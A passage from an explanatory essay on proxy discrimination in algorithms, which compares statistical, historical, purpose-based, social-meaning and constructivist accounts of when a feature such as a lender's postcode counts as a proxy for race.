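The best reply is that Hellman reads the rule too strictly. In Hellman's version, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the target *only* because of its correlation with the protected attribute. Tschantz quotes the original wording, which requires the feature's usefulness to derive "at least in part" from the disparate impact. Suppose that living in East adds 2 points to the risk of default and being Black adds 3. Without race in the model, the weight on East is 2 + 0.65 × 3 = 3.95, and about half of that comes from race. The district is therefore a proxy under the original wording but not under Hellman's. Hellman's bank is probably in the same position, since income and wealth are unlikely to explain the entire link between race and repayment.

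But if any contribution from race is enough, nearly every feature becomes a proxy, and the rule is hardly more selective than simple correlation. This reply also doesn't help with a pure case B, where race contributes nothing. There, Prince and Schwarcz can only point out that proxy discrimination, as they define it, is one kind of disparate impact, so the bank may still have to justify its policy on other grounds. That answer is reasonable if the definition is meant to pick out one mechanism, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks the refusals themselves make the district a proxy.

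### Seven elements of a proxy

Tschantz's explanation for such disputes is that people combine the same few elements in different ways. Four of these are relationships between the feature, the protected attribute and the prediction. The other three concern whether one relationship brings about another. They apply to the lender as follows:

| Element | Question about the lender | Case A | Case B |
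|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Does the district predict race? | Yes | Yes |
| Proxy use | Does the district affect the score? | Yes | Yes |
| Protected attribute unused | Does the model leave race out? | Yes | Yes |
| Bottom-line impact | Do decisions correlate with race? | Yes | Yes |
| Consequential use | Is that because the model uses the district? | Yes | Yes |
| Capacity-induced use | Does the model use the district because it predicts race? | Yes | No |
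| Substitution | Does the model use the district because it lacks race? | Yes | No |

Tschantz classifies Prince and Schwarcz's definition as a form of capacity-induced use, which is why the definition separates the two cases. Someone who cares about the refusals will look at bottom-line impact and consequential use, which are the same in both cases. So Hellman and a defender of the rule can agree on every number in case B and still disagree about whether the district is a proxy.

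The last two elements usually occur together. But even when race is available, a program that gives some weight to every useful feature might also use the district because it predicts race. In that case, the district's capacity to predict race explains its use, but the district isn't substituting for anything.

The elements have competing definitions. For capacity, some computer scientists want the prediction to work in both directions. A gym member's locker number would fail this test if the changing rooms are segregated by sex, because the number reveals the member's sex but their sex doesn't reveal the number. Others require the protected attribute to be a possible cause of the proxy. Tschantz objects with an example from Walmart, where the employer could use willingness to gather shopping carts to predict who will have low healthcare costs. Good health causes both the willingness and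 the low costs, and neither causes the other.

Tschantz doesn't endorse a single definition, but considers it more reasonable to speak of proxy discrimination when more of its elements hold, and hold more strongly. Tschantz doubts that anyone can turn the term into a rule for banning features, because the rule would be either artificially narrow or so broad that it forbade almost all classification.

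### Searching a model for proxies

A method that Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson published in 2018, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, looks inside a model for complex proxies, which several features form together. It applies to models that multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results:

score = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ

A component is any part of this sum, and it can include a fraction of a term:

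P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

Yeom and colleagues measure each component's association with the protected attribute and its influence on the score. Association is the square of the correlation between the component and the attribute. Influence is the component's variance divided by the variance of the whole score. A component is a proxy if both measures reach thresholds that the auditor sets.

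Fractions of terms matter because they can produce a stronger proxy than whole terms. In one illustration, the X₁ term affects the score a lot but is barely associated with race, while the X₂ term is associated with race but has little effect on the score. Neither term is a proxy by itself, but the sum of 70% of the X₁ term and the whole X₂ term passes the thresholds for both association and influence.

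There are infinitely many components, so a program can't check them individually. Yeom and colleagues treat each variable as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation. The smaller the angle between a component's arrow and the arrow for race, the stronger the association, so all components above the association threshold lie within a cone around race. The program looks for the longest arrow in the cone, the most influential component. An exact search can be difficult, but an approximate one takes less than a second. The approximate search never misses a proxy, but it overestimates influence, so it flags some components that aren't proxies.

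The researchers tried this on the Strategic Subject List, a score Chicago's police used to estimate people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They didn't have the model, so they trained a linear model to imitate it, using records of 290,085 Black and white people. The imitation reproduced about 80% of the variation in the scores. They found only weak proxies for race. Among components with an association with race of at least 0.03, the greatest influence on the score was about 0.11. Among those with an association of at least 0.05, it was below 0.01.

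They found much stronger proxies in a model they built to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 social and economic variables. The protected attribute was the difference between a community's Black and white population shares. One component made up of 58 variables had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. No single variable had an association above 0.73, so checking variables individually would have understated the strength of the proxy.

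The method uses no data on the target, which makes it practical for an outside auditor but unable to distinguish the lender's two cases. The district is the only feature, so it has an influence of 1 and an association of 0.44 in both. Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt a feature whose use seems justified, and the search then excludes proxies that depend on it. When they exempted gang membership in Chicago, every remaining component had an association below 0.033. But the method can't determine whether using gang membership is justified.

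The thresholds are also a matter of judgement. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either much above 0.05. Even an association of 0.05 means that the averages of two equally sized groups are 0.45 standard deviations apart.

A more recent definition applies to single decisions. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, explain a decision by finding a minimal set of facts about the person that guarantees it. If everyone in the real world who fits those facts has the same protected attribute, the explanation involves proxy discrimination. In their example, from German credit data, a man named Yahya is rated a good risk partly because he is single and wants to buy a car. The data contain no single women borrowing for a car, so this explanation can only apply to men.

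This definition is much stricter than the others because it requires certainty. The lender's district would not qualify, since 100 white applicants live in East. The definition also depends on the dataset accurately reflecting who exists, and the next day a lender might meet a single woman who wants a car. Sonna and Grastien present their work as a proof of concept, and it concerns gender, not race.

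### Estimating with race, then averaging it out

If leaving race out creates the proxy effect, putting it back in can remove it. Yang and Dobbie recommend doing this in two steps, following a method that the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor developed in 2011. First, the developer fits the model with race included, so that the weights on the other features no longer contain any proxy effect. Then, when scoring people, the developer gives everyone the same value for race, namely the average:

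prediction = b₀ + b₁ × (the person's own features) + b₂ × (average of the race variable)

In case A the weights are 5 for the constant, 0 for East and 5 for Black, and 36% of applicants are Black. Everyone therefore gets a predicted risk of 5 + 5 × 0.36 = 6.8%. This is below the 7% cut-off, so the lender accepts all 1,000 applicants. In case B the predictions stay at 9% and 5%, and the lender still refuses everyone in East.

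Yang and Dobbie also propose fitting the model only on white people and applying the weights to everyone. The argument is that some data may be less reliable for Black people. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, for instance, the link between a criminal record and future behaviour may be easier to measure among white defendants.

They tested both versions on 264,379 New York City court cases from November 2008 to November 2013, all involving Black or white men whom judges had released before trial. The target was failure to appear in court, which happened in 16% of cases with Black defendants and 10% of cases with white defendants. The features, such as age, current charge and previous convictions, resembled those of a widely used risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment.

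Every feature correlated with race, and adding race to the model shifted nearly all the weights, but most shifts were small. A charge of driving under the influence lowered the predicted risk by 7.2 points in the model without race and 6.4 in the model with it. Being ten years older lowered it by 2.8 points without race and 2.6 with it. The weight on previous failures to appear hardly changed.

Yang and Dobbie then simulated what would happen if the city used each model to release the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk:

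| Model | Black share of those released | Failure to appear among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Leaves race out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Averages race out | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Fits on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

About 76% of the sample was Black. Averaging out race raised the Black share of those released by 0.9 percentage points, with almost no increase in missed court dates. Yang and Dobbie estimate that this would mean roughly 3,500 more Black defendants released over the period. They seem to have applied the 0.9-point increase to all 379,048 cases with a bail hearing. Only half of the defendants in those cases would be released in the simulation, so the number seems closer to 1,700.

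Yang and Dobbie conclude that race-blind algorithms produce substantial proxy effects, but in their own data, leaving race out raised the Black share by 5.9 points, more than six times as much as the correction added. The correction also mattered less when the city released more people. At a release rate of 70%, it added 0.4 points, and the version fitted on white defendants selected slightly fewer Black defendants for release than the model that left race out. The differences may be small partly because none of these models predicts well. Even the one that used race explained less than 5% of the variation in who missed court.

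The simulation also assumes that the data are sound. Researchers can observe missed court dates only for defendants whom judges released, and those defendants may differ from the ones judges detained. The correction doesn't repair biased records either. If discriminatory policing gave a man a longer criminal record, that record still counts against him. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge this and know of no systematic solution. They also accept the racial gaps that remain after the correction, which they don't consider unwarranted. Critics who think race can't be separated from its correlates reject this distinction between unwarranted gaps and the rest.

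Newer corrections are applied at other stages. Sharma's adjustment changes the features themselves, which are chosen without regard to the target, so it would treat the lender's district the same way in both cases, while Yang and Dobbie's correction changes only case A. In insurance, Huang and Hooker cite 2025 research by Huang and Shimao showing that correcting the model that predicts claims may not lead to fair prices. Insurers also set prices according to how customers respond to them, which can bring back the differences that the correction removed.

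## Proxies defined by history or by purpose

Statistical tests can measure how closely district, race and default are correlated in the lender's case, but not whether refusing people from East is a decision about race or about something that accompanies it. Ice cream sales predict drownings because both rise in hot weather, but sales figures are not about drownings. Some philosophers think that whether a feature is about race depends on how its link with race came about. On a rival view, which American constitutional law largely follows, it depends on what the decision-maker was trying to do.

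### Johnson's argument

In *The Hard Proxy Problem* (a 2024 lecture, published as a journal article in 2025), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that we can't stop programs from using proxies until we know what makes a feature a proxy. Without that knowledge, a developer who removes suspect features can't know when to stop.

Johnson's subtitle, "Proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional", is a pun on two senses of the word. In everyday English, "intentional" means done on purpose. In philosophy, it can also mean being about something, as a map of Paris is about Paris. Johnson claims that a proxy is about the group it stands in for, even if nobody chose it on purpose.

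The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model without data on race can base decisions on race only if it works out race for itself or uses a feature that stands in for race.
2. A feature can stand in for race without anyone intending it to.
3. Correlation with race doesn't make a feature stand in for race.
4. What a representation is about depends partly on its history and surroundings, and not only on what happens inside the system that uses it.
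5. The history that ties an apparently neutral feature to a racial group is discrimination against that group.

Johnson concludes that a feature is a proxy for a group if discrimination against the group explains why the feature picks out the people it does. Hellman quotes the published article, which requires "a causal-explanatory chain that is initiated by acts of discrimination".

The objection to requiring intentions is that a training program has none, and its developers may never have thought about race. In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Bias*, Johnson had already argued that bias in both programs and people can emerge from seemingly innocuous ways of processing information. Johnson thinks theories based on correlation have the opposite fault of requiring too little. The published article calls the focus on correlation "a red herring".

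The fourth premise comes from anti-individualism, a position in the philosophy of mind. A photograph of one identical twin resembles both, but it is a photograph of the twin who stood in front of the camera. Studying the print would not reveal which twin that was. Similarly, studying the lender's model and its weights would not reveal whether the district is about race, since that depends on how East became the place it is. York University's *Cognitive Science Speaker Series talk examines 'The Proxy Problem' in machine learning*, a notice of an earlier version of the lecture, attributes a strict form of this conclusion to Johnson, in which features represent a group "when and only when" they depend on discriminatory practices against its members.

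Johnson treats a model that infers race as a separate and simpler case. If a program combined surname, bank and district into an internal estimate of each applicant's race and refused people based on it, Johnson would call this ordinary discrimination, because the program represents race explicitly. But the estimate would have to influence the decision. The X-ray models that Kim and colleagues studied, for example, contained information about race but hardly used the part that the researchers could remove.

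### A proxy that no longer predicts race

Johnson calls this the "Pure Explanatory Theory", because a feature can be a proxy without any present correlation with the group. To see what this means, imagine that banks refused mortgages in East for decades because Black families lived there. Houses fell into disrepair, and residents had no property to borrow against or leave to their children. Later many people moved, and today each district is 36% Black:

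| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 144 | 256 | 400 |
| West | 216 | 384 | 600 |
| Both | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

East never recovered, so its residents still default more often, and the lender refuses them all. It now turns away 40% of Black applicants and 40% of white ones. An applicant's district doesn't predict their race, so no statistical test would identify it as a proxy. On Johnson's theory it is still a proxy, because the old discrimination explains why the lender's rule picks out these borrowers.

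This view has some merit, because the lender is still refusing loans in a neighbourhood that earlier lenders ruined for racial reasons, and it seems odd that its policy should stop having anything to do with race because some families moved. But 256 of the 400 people it refuses are white, and Black applicants do no worse than white ones. Many people would say that those refused are suffering the effects of past racial discrimination but are not being racially discriminated against now.

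The theory also has to specify how much of the explanation must be discrimination. In the United States, past discrimination has affected where people live, what they earn and what their parents owned. If any contribution is enough, most features in a credit file are proxies for race. Prince and Schwarcz's phrase "at least in part" raises the same problem.

It is also unclear what the history has to explain. Suppose East is mostly Black because of segregation, but its residents default because a factory closed. Discrimination then explains who lives in the district but not why living there predicts default. In a 2023 paper, Hellman set out and then criticised an account on which that would be enough, because it required only that the feature now correlate with race and that a history of injustice explain the correlation. Hellman describes Johnson's theory in two ways, as about why a feature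 picks out certain people and as about why it predicts the target. The lender's district would be a proxy under the first description but probably not under the second.

### Whether moral intuitions can settle it

The fifth premise rests largely on examples. Johnson assumes that if a case feels "morally dubious", its proxy must have a robust explanatory connection to the protected group. Johnson accepts that this feeling is fallible but considers it a useful guide, because people's intuitions are strongest in such cases.

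Hellman objects that when people feel uneasy about a lender's use of postcodes, their intuition may be that the law should treat postcodes like race. In that case, Johnson has identified which features people want to restrict rather than which ones are about race.

Johnson could answer that evidence for a thing isn't the thing itself. A doctor uses pain to locate a fracture, but a fracture isn't a kind of pain. The finished theory refers only to past discrimination and what it explains, and it can count something as a proxy even when few people object to its use. For example, a charity might give grants to residents of districts that banks once redlined, to make up for the damage. Past discrimination explains why those people qualify, so the district is a proxy on Johnson's theory, although few people would find the grants dubious.

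This answers the charge that the theory just relabels what people disapprove of, but it doesn't show that Johnson's method supports the theory over its rivals. People are also uneasy about the life insurer that uses membership of a genetic support group, so by Johnson's guide, membership should have a robust connection to genetic risk. It does, but the connection has nothing to do with past discrimination. Hellman points out that people with a genetic predisposition to a disease might well seek each other's company in a society that had never mistreated them.

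### Hellman's alternative

Hellman sorts definitions of a proxy into three families. Statistical definitions, like Prince and Schwarcz's, depend on how the feature, the protected attribute and the target are related in the data. Historical definitions, like Johnson's, depend on whether past injustice lies behind the relationship. Intentional definitions require someone to have chosen the feature in order to select people with the protected attribute. Hellman thinks historical definitions cover unintentional redlining but not the genetic support group, that Prince and Schwarcz's does the reverse, and that intentional definitions cover neither.

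Hellman thinks no single definition of "proxy" is correct, at least as a description, because people use the word in all these ways and no fact settles which is right. Other philosophers might instead take such counterexamples as a reason to keep looking for the correct definition. People who ask whether a feature is a proxy for race usually want to know whether a decision based on it should face the same legal and moral scrutiny as a decision based on race. If it should, Hellman calls the feature a normative proxy.

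Calling a feature a normative proxy means that using it requires as strong a justification as using race would. Such a justification occasionally exists, so the label alone doesn't condemn the feature. The approach also avoids some disputes about what the protected attributes include. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, we don't need to decide whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or part of it, because the employer needs the same justification either way. Hellman hopes this will make the debate over whether the correlates of race are part of race itself less pressing.

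What makes something a normative proxy depends on the practice in question. In Hellman's example, Sarah can't attend a meeting of her private club, so she signs a form that lets Paul vote for her. Paul is her proxy whether or not his opinions correlate with hers. Now suppose the rules let the club's president choose who votes in Sarah's place. That person would be her proxy under the rules, but Hellman thinks the rules would be wrong, because a vote is supposed to be the member's own choice. We need to know what voting is for before we can say who should count as a voting proxy. Similarly, we need to know what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes before we can say what should count as a proxy for race.

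Hellman uses the philosopher Lily Hu's distinction between two views of what discrimination is, the reasons view and the causes view. Suppose Jack is choosing whether to hire Jane, who is white, or Jamal, who is Black. He sincerely believes that race is irrelevant, but he unconsciously rates Jamal lower because of it and hires Jane. On the reasons view, Jack does not discriminate by race, because people do so only if they themselves treat race as a reason for what they do. On the causes view, he does, because Jamal's race caused the lower rating.

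The reasons view allows only intentional definitions of a proxy, while the causes view allows all three families of definitions. Someone who holds the causes view must therefore also explain why the law protects race. Hellman answers that treating people differently by race is more likely to demean them than doing so by, say, the first letter of their surname. On this account, a feature is a normative proxy for race if race helps to cause the outcome through that feature and if using the feature expresses something similar to what using race expresses.

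Hellman doesn't defend that answer in the paper, and a different one would change which features count as proxies. Someone who thinks the law protects race to stop a disadvantaged group from falling further behind would care more about a decision's effect on the group than about what the decision expresses.

### The case for requiring a purpose

Defenders of intentional definitions can appeal to the ordinary meaning of "proxy". Paul is Sarah's proxy because she appointed him. On this view, a district is a proxy for race only if someone uses it as one, such as a bank manager who wants to keep Black customers out and knows where they live. Without such a person, a lender is avoiding risky loans in a population where risk is unevenly spread. The resulting disparity may be unjust, but its causes lie in housing, wages and inherited wealth, and the lender did not select anyone by race.

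This view also explains why people judge two lenders differently when their refusals are identical. If one chose East to exclude Black applicants and the other chose it because a factory had closed, only the first treated anyone's race as a reason to refuse them. The view gives lenders a rule they can follow, because they can avoid choosing features for their racial effect without researching the history of every postcode. The separate rule on disparate impact can still apply, so lenders would not necessarily be free to ignore disparities.

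The comparison with voting is of limited help because, as Hellman notes, the intention that matters there is that of the person represented, Sarah, whereas in discrimination it is the decision-maker's. Jack's case is a more serious problem. If unconscious bias can amount to discrimination, then discrimination in general doesn't require a purpose, and it is hard to see why discrimination by proxy should.

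The view also implies that machine learning almost never produces proxies for race, since a program has no reasons of its own and few developers instruct one to find substitutes for race. Defenders of the view can accept this. Alternatively, Hellman suggests, some processes inside a program may be enough like acting for a reason to count as doing so, but she leaves this open.

A purpose test is also difficult to apply in practice because people can hide a forbidden purpose. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, an article about the aftermath of the 2023 Supreme Court ruling against race-conscious university admissions, describes a bank whose model predicts more defaults among divorced people. The bank may not refuse loans because of marital status, but it can see applicants' surname changes and how many joint accounts they have. Under a purpose test, it may use these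 facts so long as it isn't trying to exclude divorced people. The article casts doubt on claims of innocence when a variable correlates strongly and conspicuously with race but does little to achieve a lawful goal.

Statistics therefore still matter under a purpose test, as evidence of what someone wanted. If the district barely improved the lender's predictions and the lender kept it anyway, we would have reason to suspect a racial motive. But a lender that learns of the racial effect from a newspaper and keeps its model for the profit acts in spite of that effect, not because of it. A strict purpose test would allow this, just as the Supreme Court in 1979 upheld a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men. Critics find this the view's least attractive part, since the lender now knows what it is doing and could stop.

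### Hard cases

The table applies simple correlation and the three other approaches to five cases. The verdicts on social meaning in the first three cases are Hellman's. The other entries follow from the definitions, some less certainly than others.

| Is the feature a proxy? | Correlation | Past discrimination | Purpose | Social meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring program marks down graduates of women's colleges | Yes, weakly | Probably | No | Yes |
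| A university favours first-generation students to admit more Black and Latino applicants | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| A lender refuses a redlined district that is still mostly Black | Yes | Yes | No | Plausibly |
| A lender refuses a mostly Black district with no history of segregation | Yes | No | No | Probably not |
| A lender refuses a redlined district that is now as mixed as the rest of the city | No | Yes | No | Depends on what people remember |

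In the women's college example, a program marks down job applicants who went to Wellesley or Smith. Suppose 50 of 10,000 applicants did, all of them women, and half of all applicants are women. The correlation between attending one of these colleges and being a woman is only 0.07, because most women went elsewhere. Yet every applicant the program marks down for this reason is a woman. Prince and Schwarcz would call the colleges a proxy if attending one predicted poor results only because the employer had promoted women less often. Johnson's theory probably also counts them as a proxy, since women's colleges grew up when many other colleges refused to admit women. For Hellman, rejecting Wellesley graduates expresses much the same thing as rejecting women, because people know Wellesley as a women's college.

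Under a purpose test, the program's penalty for women's colleges is a proxy for sex only if someone wanted fewer women. Defenders of the test can say that the program has a disparate impact, which the employer will struggle to justify. That may produce the right result for the applicants, but it means treating the link between the penalty and sex as a coincidence.

Suppose a university favours first-generation students, whose parents did not graduate from college, in order to admit more Black and Latino applicants. Anyone who thinks purpose is enough to create a proxy must treat this like a preference for race itself. A July 2025 memorandum from the US Attorney General takes a similar position. Hellman notes that it is unsettled in law whether purpose is enough or merely necessary. On Johnson's theory the preference probably involves a proxy as well, because schools and universities excluded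 earlier generations of Black families. Hellman disagrees with both views because favouring first-generation students is much less likely to demean anyone than favouring people by race. The university's motive has no special importance on the causes view.

A postcode can be mostly Black without a history of segregation. Suppose a new town's hospital recruited nurses from Ghana and Nigeria who settled nearby, and the district around it is now 75% Black. The district also floods, so a lender refuses to lend there. The share of Black applicants who lose out could be just as high as in East. But discrimination didn't produce the pattern and the lender isn't trying to exclude Black applicants, so the postcode isn't a proxy under either Johnson's theory or a purpose test. Anyone who considers it a proxy must rely on its correlation with race or on how the refusals affect residents.

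Hellman's approach is harder to apply to this town. Postcodes have racial associations because of redlining, but Hellman holds that this history matters only through its social salience. If residents know what banks did in other cities, they may take the refusals as an insult to Black people, and the postcode might then become a normative proxy even though nobody ever practised redlining there. If everyone forgot that banks had redlined East, the district would lose its racial meaning and might stop being a normative proxy, whereas under Johnson's theory forgetting would make no difference.

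### Judging a system by its effects

In *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, Kassam and Marino (2022) start from structural theories of racism, such as that of the philosopher Charles Mills, which locate racism in institutions and unequal power, not only in people's attitudes. In their view, an algorithm is racially discriminatory if its use harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial stratification, the ranking of racial groups by wealth, power and opportunity. They set aside the question of what a feature is about, and they limit their claim to race in the United States.

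They would therefore ask what happens to the 300 Black applicants from East whom the lender refused in the original example. Even if 10% of them would have defaulted, the other 270 would have repaid. If they can't buy homes or start businesses, their families will have less wealth, and a future model may rate them as even riskier. Kassam and Marino describe similar feedback loops in other areas. A harsher sentence can lead to more contact with the criminal justice system, which seems to confirm the prediction used to justify the sentence.

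Accurate predictions are no defence on this approach. Suppose a company promotes Black employees less often because of racism, and a hiring program predicts who will be promoted. If the racism continues, the program may be right every time, and the company will use it to hire fewer Black people. Many tests of algorithmic fairness compare error rates between groups, and a program that makes no errors would pass them all.

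Kassam and Marino's approach can also justify treating groups differently. They cite the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argues that wrongful imprisonment does more damage in Black communities than in white ones. For some crimes, Huq would therefore require a higher predicted risk before the authorities act against a Black suspect. Hellman objected in 2020 that benefits to some members of a group can't make up for unfairness to others. Kassam and Marino reply that fairness may not be the central value in antiracism.

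Under that reply, the only justification available to a white defendant detained at a score that would have set a Black defendant free concerns the position of groups. Someone who thinks discrimination is primarily a wrong to an individual will not accept it. Kassam and Marino consider the focus on groups an advantage, partly because it allows for collective responsibility when nobody in particular is to blame. They also reject the argument that a company owes such efforts only to its shareholders, because managers must still act within the limits of morality.

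But the effects of a decision can be hard to judge. Among the 300 refused applicants, 30 would have defaulted, and a family that defaults can lose its savings or its home. Whether lending to all 300 would narrow the wealth gap depends on how much the 30 would lose and the other 270 would gain, and Kassam and Marino don't explain how to weigh the losses against the gains. The same problem arises in the district that is now evenly mixed, where the lender refuses 40% of each group. If Black families there have less wealth to fall back on, the refusals could still leave them further behind.

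## Whether race can be separated from its correlates

The definitions of a proxy discussed so far treat race and the district a lender considers as separate things, and differ over what has to link them. Constructivists about race dispute this separation, because they hold that where people live, how they were schooled and how the police treat them are part of what race is. If so, a lender that refuses everyone from East may be acting on race itself, and there is no need to look for a proxy.

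Whether a trait is part of race or only correlated with it matters a great deal in law. Hellman points out that someone who acts on a trait that is part of race acts on race, and so has to meet a much heavier burden of justification than someone whose neutral rule has unequal effects. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) notes that in the European Union, an objective justification can be a defence to indirect discrimination but generally not to direct discrimination.

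### The effect of race with everything else equal

On the causal view, a person suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race caused them to be treated worse. The lender's case can be drawn as a diagram of race, district and refusal, with an arrow wherever one affects another. One arrow runs from race to district, because segregation and inherited wealth led Black and white families to live in different places. Another runs from district to refusal. If a loan officer also met the applicants and marked down those who were Black, a third arrow would run directly from race to refusal.

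That third arrow is the direct effect of race, and most causal tests of discrimination try to measure it. They compare the decisions that the same people would get under two races:

effect = E[Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)]

Y is the decision, b and w stand for Black and white, x is everything else about the case, and E is the average over everyone in the study.

Race has no direct effect on the lender's decisions, because its model doesn't use race and an applicant from East gets the same answer whatever their race. But if the district changes along with race, being Black raises the chance of refusal by 67.7 percentage points, since 83.3% of Black applicants and 15.6% of white ones live in East. Some newer tests count only the effects that run along certain paths in the diagram, so the result can be 0 or 67.7 points depending on whether they include the path through the district.

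The best-known experiments of this kind are audit studies. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes one from 2004 in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Because the names were random, applicants' qualifications could not explain the gap.

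The causal view has the advantage of specifying a comparison in advance, and the result can show either an effect of race or no effect. The view is also close to how American courts reason. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described its test for sex discrimination in employment as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". In *Comcast*, decided the same year, it required plaintiffs to prove that they would not have suffered their loss but for race.

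### Race as a social position

Most social scientists regard race as a social construction. As *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) explains, this means that historical events and political power produced the categories, which could have been very different. It doesn't mean that race is unreal.

Constructivists disagree about what a person's race consists of. Mossé and colleagues call a theory "thin" if it includes only appearance and ancestry, and "thick" if it adds social facts. Taylor's thick theory includes a person's position in the work, insurance and housing conditions that go with certain looks and ancestry. Charles Mills's uses seven criteria, including culture, experience and how people identify themselves.

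Thick theories rely on a distinction between causing something and being part of it. A cold causes a cough, but a lease doesn't cause someone to be a tenant, because being a tenant consists of having a lease. A thick constructivist thinks that living in a segregated district is more like a part of being Black than a cause of it.

Hu (2024), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, applies this idea to algorithms. The argument can be set out in five steps:

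1. An algorithm uses a feature that correlates with race, and we want to know whether its decisions are made on the basis of race.
2. The usual approach is to identify the effects of race and then decide which of them count. This assumes that race is something separate from those effects.
3. But to have a race is to occupy a social position, which people are given because of how they look. A set of statistical regularities describes the position.
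4. Some correlations with race are therefore part of what race is.
5. Acting on those correlations is acting on the basis of race.

For the lender, the regularities would include where Black people tend to live and how much wealth their families have. If living in a district like East is part of the position, refusing its residents is a decision on the basis of race, whatever the lender intended. This is true whether default follows race or the district, the difference between cases A and B. Hu's account also differs from Johnson's, which depends on past discrimination. On Hu's account, refusals in the redlined district would probably not be racial, because the district is now as mixed as the rest of the city and living there no longer goes with being Black.

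*Disparate Causes, pt. I*, a 2019 essay in Phenomenal World, points out that audit studies compare applicants named Greg and Jamal, not Katie and Claire. If race were just a surface trait, discrimination would be wrong only because employers were reacting irrationally to an irrelevant detail, and preferring Katies to Claires would be wrong in the same way. Researchers choose Greg and Jamal because those names are tied to the social history of being white or Black.

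This is good evidence that social history explains why racial discrimination matters, but weaker evidence that the history is part of anyone's race. A thin constructivist can say that Jamal's race consists of his looks and ancestry, and that treating people worse for their race is especially harmful because of what society has done to people who share those traits.

If the thick view is right, however, "everything else equal" becomes hard to interpret. A causal model must allow us to change each cause separately, a requirement known as modularity. We can't change an object from red to blue and keep it crimson, because being crimson is a way of being red. Similarly, if neighbourhood, schooling and name are part of race, we can't change someone's race and keep those the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann have argued since 2020 that this makes the standard causal models unsuitable for studying racial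 discrimination.

### What a prosecutor perceives

Many researchers think they can avoid the problem by studying perceived race, because an audit study changes what an employer believes about an applicant, not the applicant's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask in response what that belief includes.

One thought experiment describes a society that believes in witches, who supposedly have occult powers and fly on brooms. Pointed hats and warts are signs of a witch, but the official test is whether a woman weighs less than a duck. A visiting anthropologist shows people a woman waving a small stick and moving her lips, and records whether they scream. One group sees her with a hat and warts, and the other sees her without them. If viewers took the hat only as a sign of the woman's weight, both groups would see the same act by women of different weights. More plausibly, one group sees a witch casting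 a spell, and the other sees someone talking to herself and moving a branch.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that perceiving race works in a similar way. Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of a Black arrestee and a white arrestee, neither of whom has been arrested before. If the prosecutor believes that Black people are more likely to be arrested at some point in their lives, the clean record is more surprising in the Black arrestee's file. The formula above uses the same x for both people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann replace it with bx for the Black arrestee and wx for the white arrestee, because the prosecutor never considers the record apart from the person it belongs to.

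Adding more information doesn't solve this. The researcher might tell the prosecutor that police arrested both people in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann observe that this gives the arrestees the same place of arrest but also introduces a difference between them, since the prosecutor may expect to find a Black person there but not a white one.

The difficulty isn't only psychological. Suppose police make an arrest for one in five offences by Black people and one in ten by white people. On average, a Black person would then have two arrests after 10 offences, and a white person would have two after 20. A study that matches Black and white people by arrests therefore doesn't match them by conduct, or vice versa.

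Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers must make a moral decision about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. They discuss a 2022 study by Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees with similar files at similar rates. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging, and treated any discrimination at the arrest stage as a separate matter. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the effect of race on charging can't be separated from earlier discrimination if that discrimination shaped what prosecutors now associate with race.

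The same reasoning applies when white people are treated worse. Suppose prosecutors charge white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same number of prior arrests. On the causal view, this is discrimination against white people. For Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, whether it is discrimination depends on whether prosecutors may take into account that discriminatory policing lengthens Black people's records.

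Audit studies still have value, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept many of the studies' moral conclusions. They also agree that researchers can test what people associate with race. A causal study can measure exactly what it set out to measure, but it can't show that the result is discrimination, or that there is none, without a further moral premise.

The argument about perception doesn't apply directly to algorithms. When a program gives every prior arrest the same weight, no one's associations affect how the arrests are counted. A constructivist who says such a program acts on race needs Hu's other argument, about social position. But the developer still makes a moral decision, because giving equal scores to people with equal arrest records treats the record, rather than the conduct behind it, as the relevant similarity between them.

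### A causal model with two levels

Mossé and colleagues accept the thick view for the sake of argument but still try to defend the causal one. They start with a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, it does so because the object is crimson, and also because the object is red. These explanations belong in separate models, one with fine shades and one with broad colours. Mossé and colleagues call the models causally consistent if both give the same answer about the effect of a change. For example, turning a crimson object cyan stops the pecking in the first model, and turning a red object blue stops it in the second.

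On one view, race is related to looks, ancestry, name, schooling and neighbourhood as red is related to its shades. A causal model can include either race or these constituents. Modularity, the condition that one variable can be changed without disturbing the mechanisms that govern the others, has to hold within each model but not between them. Nobody can change a person's race without changing some of its constituents, but this is no more of a problem than the fact that a crimson object cannot stop being red without ceasing to be crimson. An audit study that changes an applicant's name from Greg to Jamal changes one of the constituents of race, and so can reveal an effect of race.

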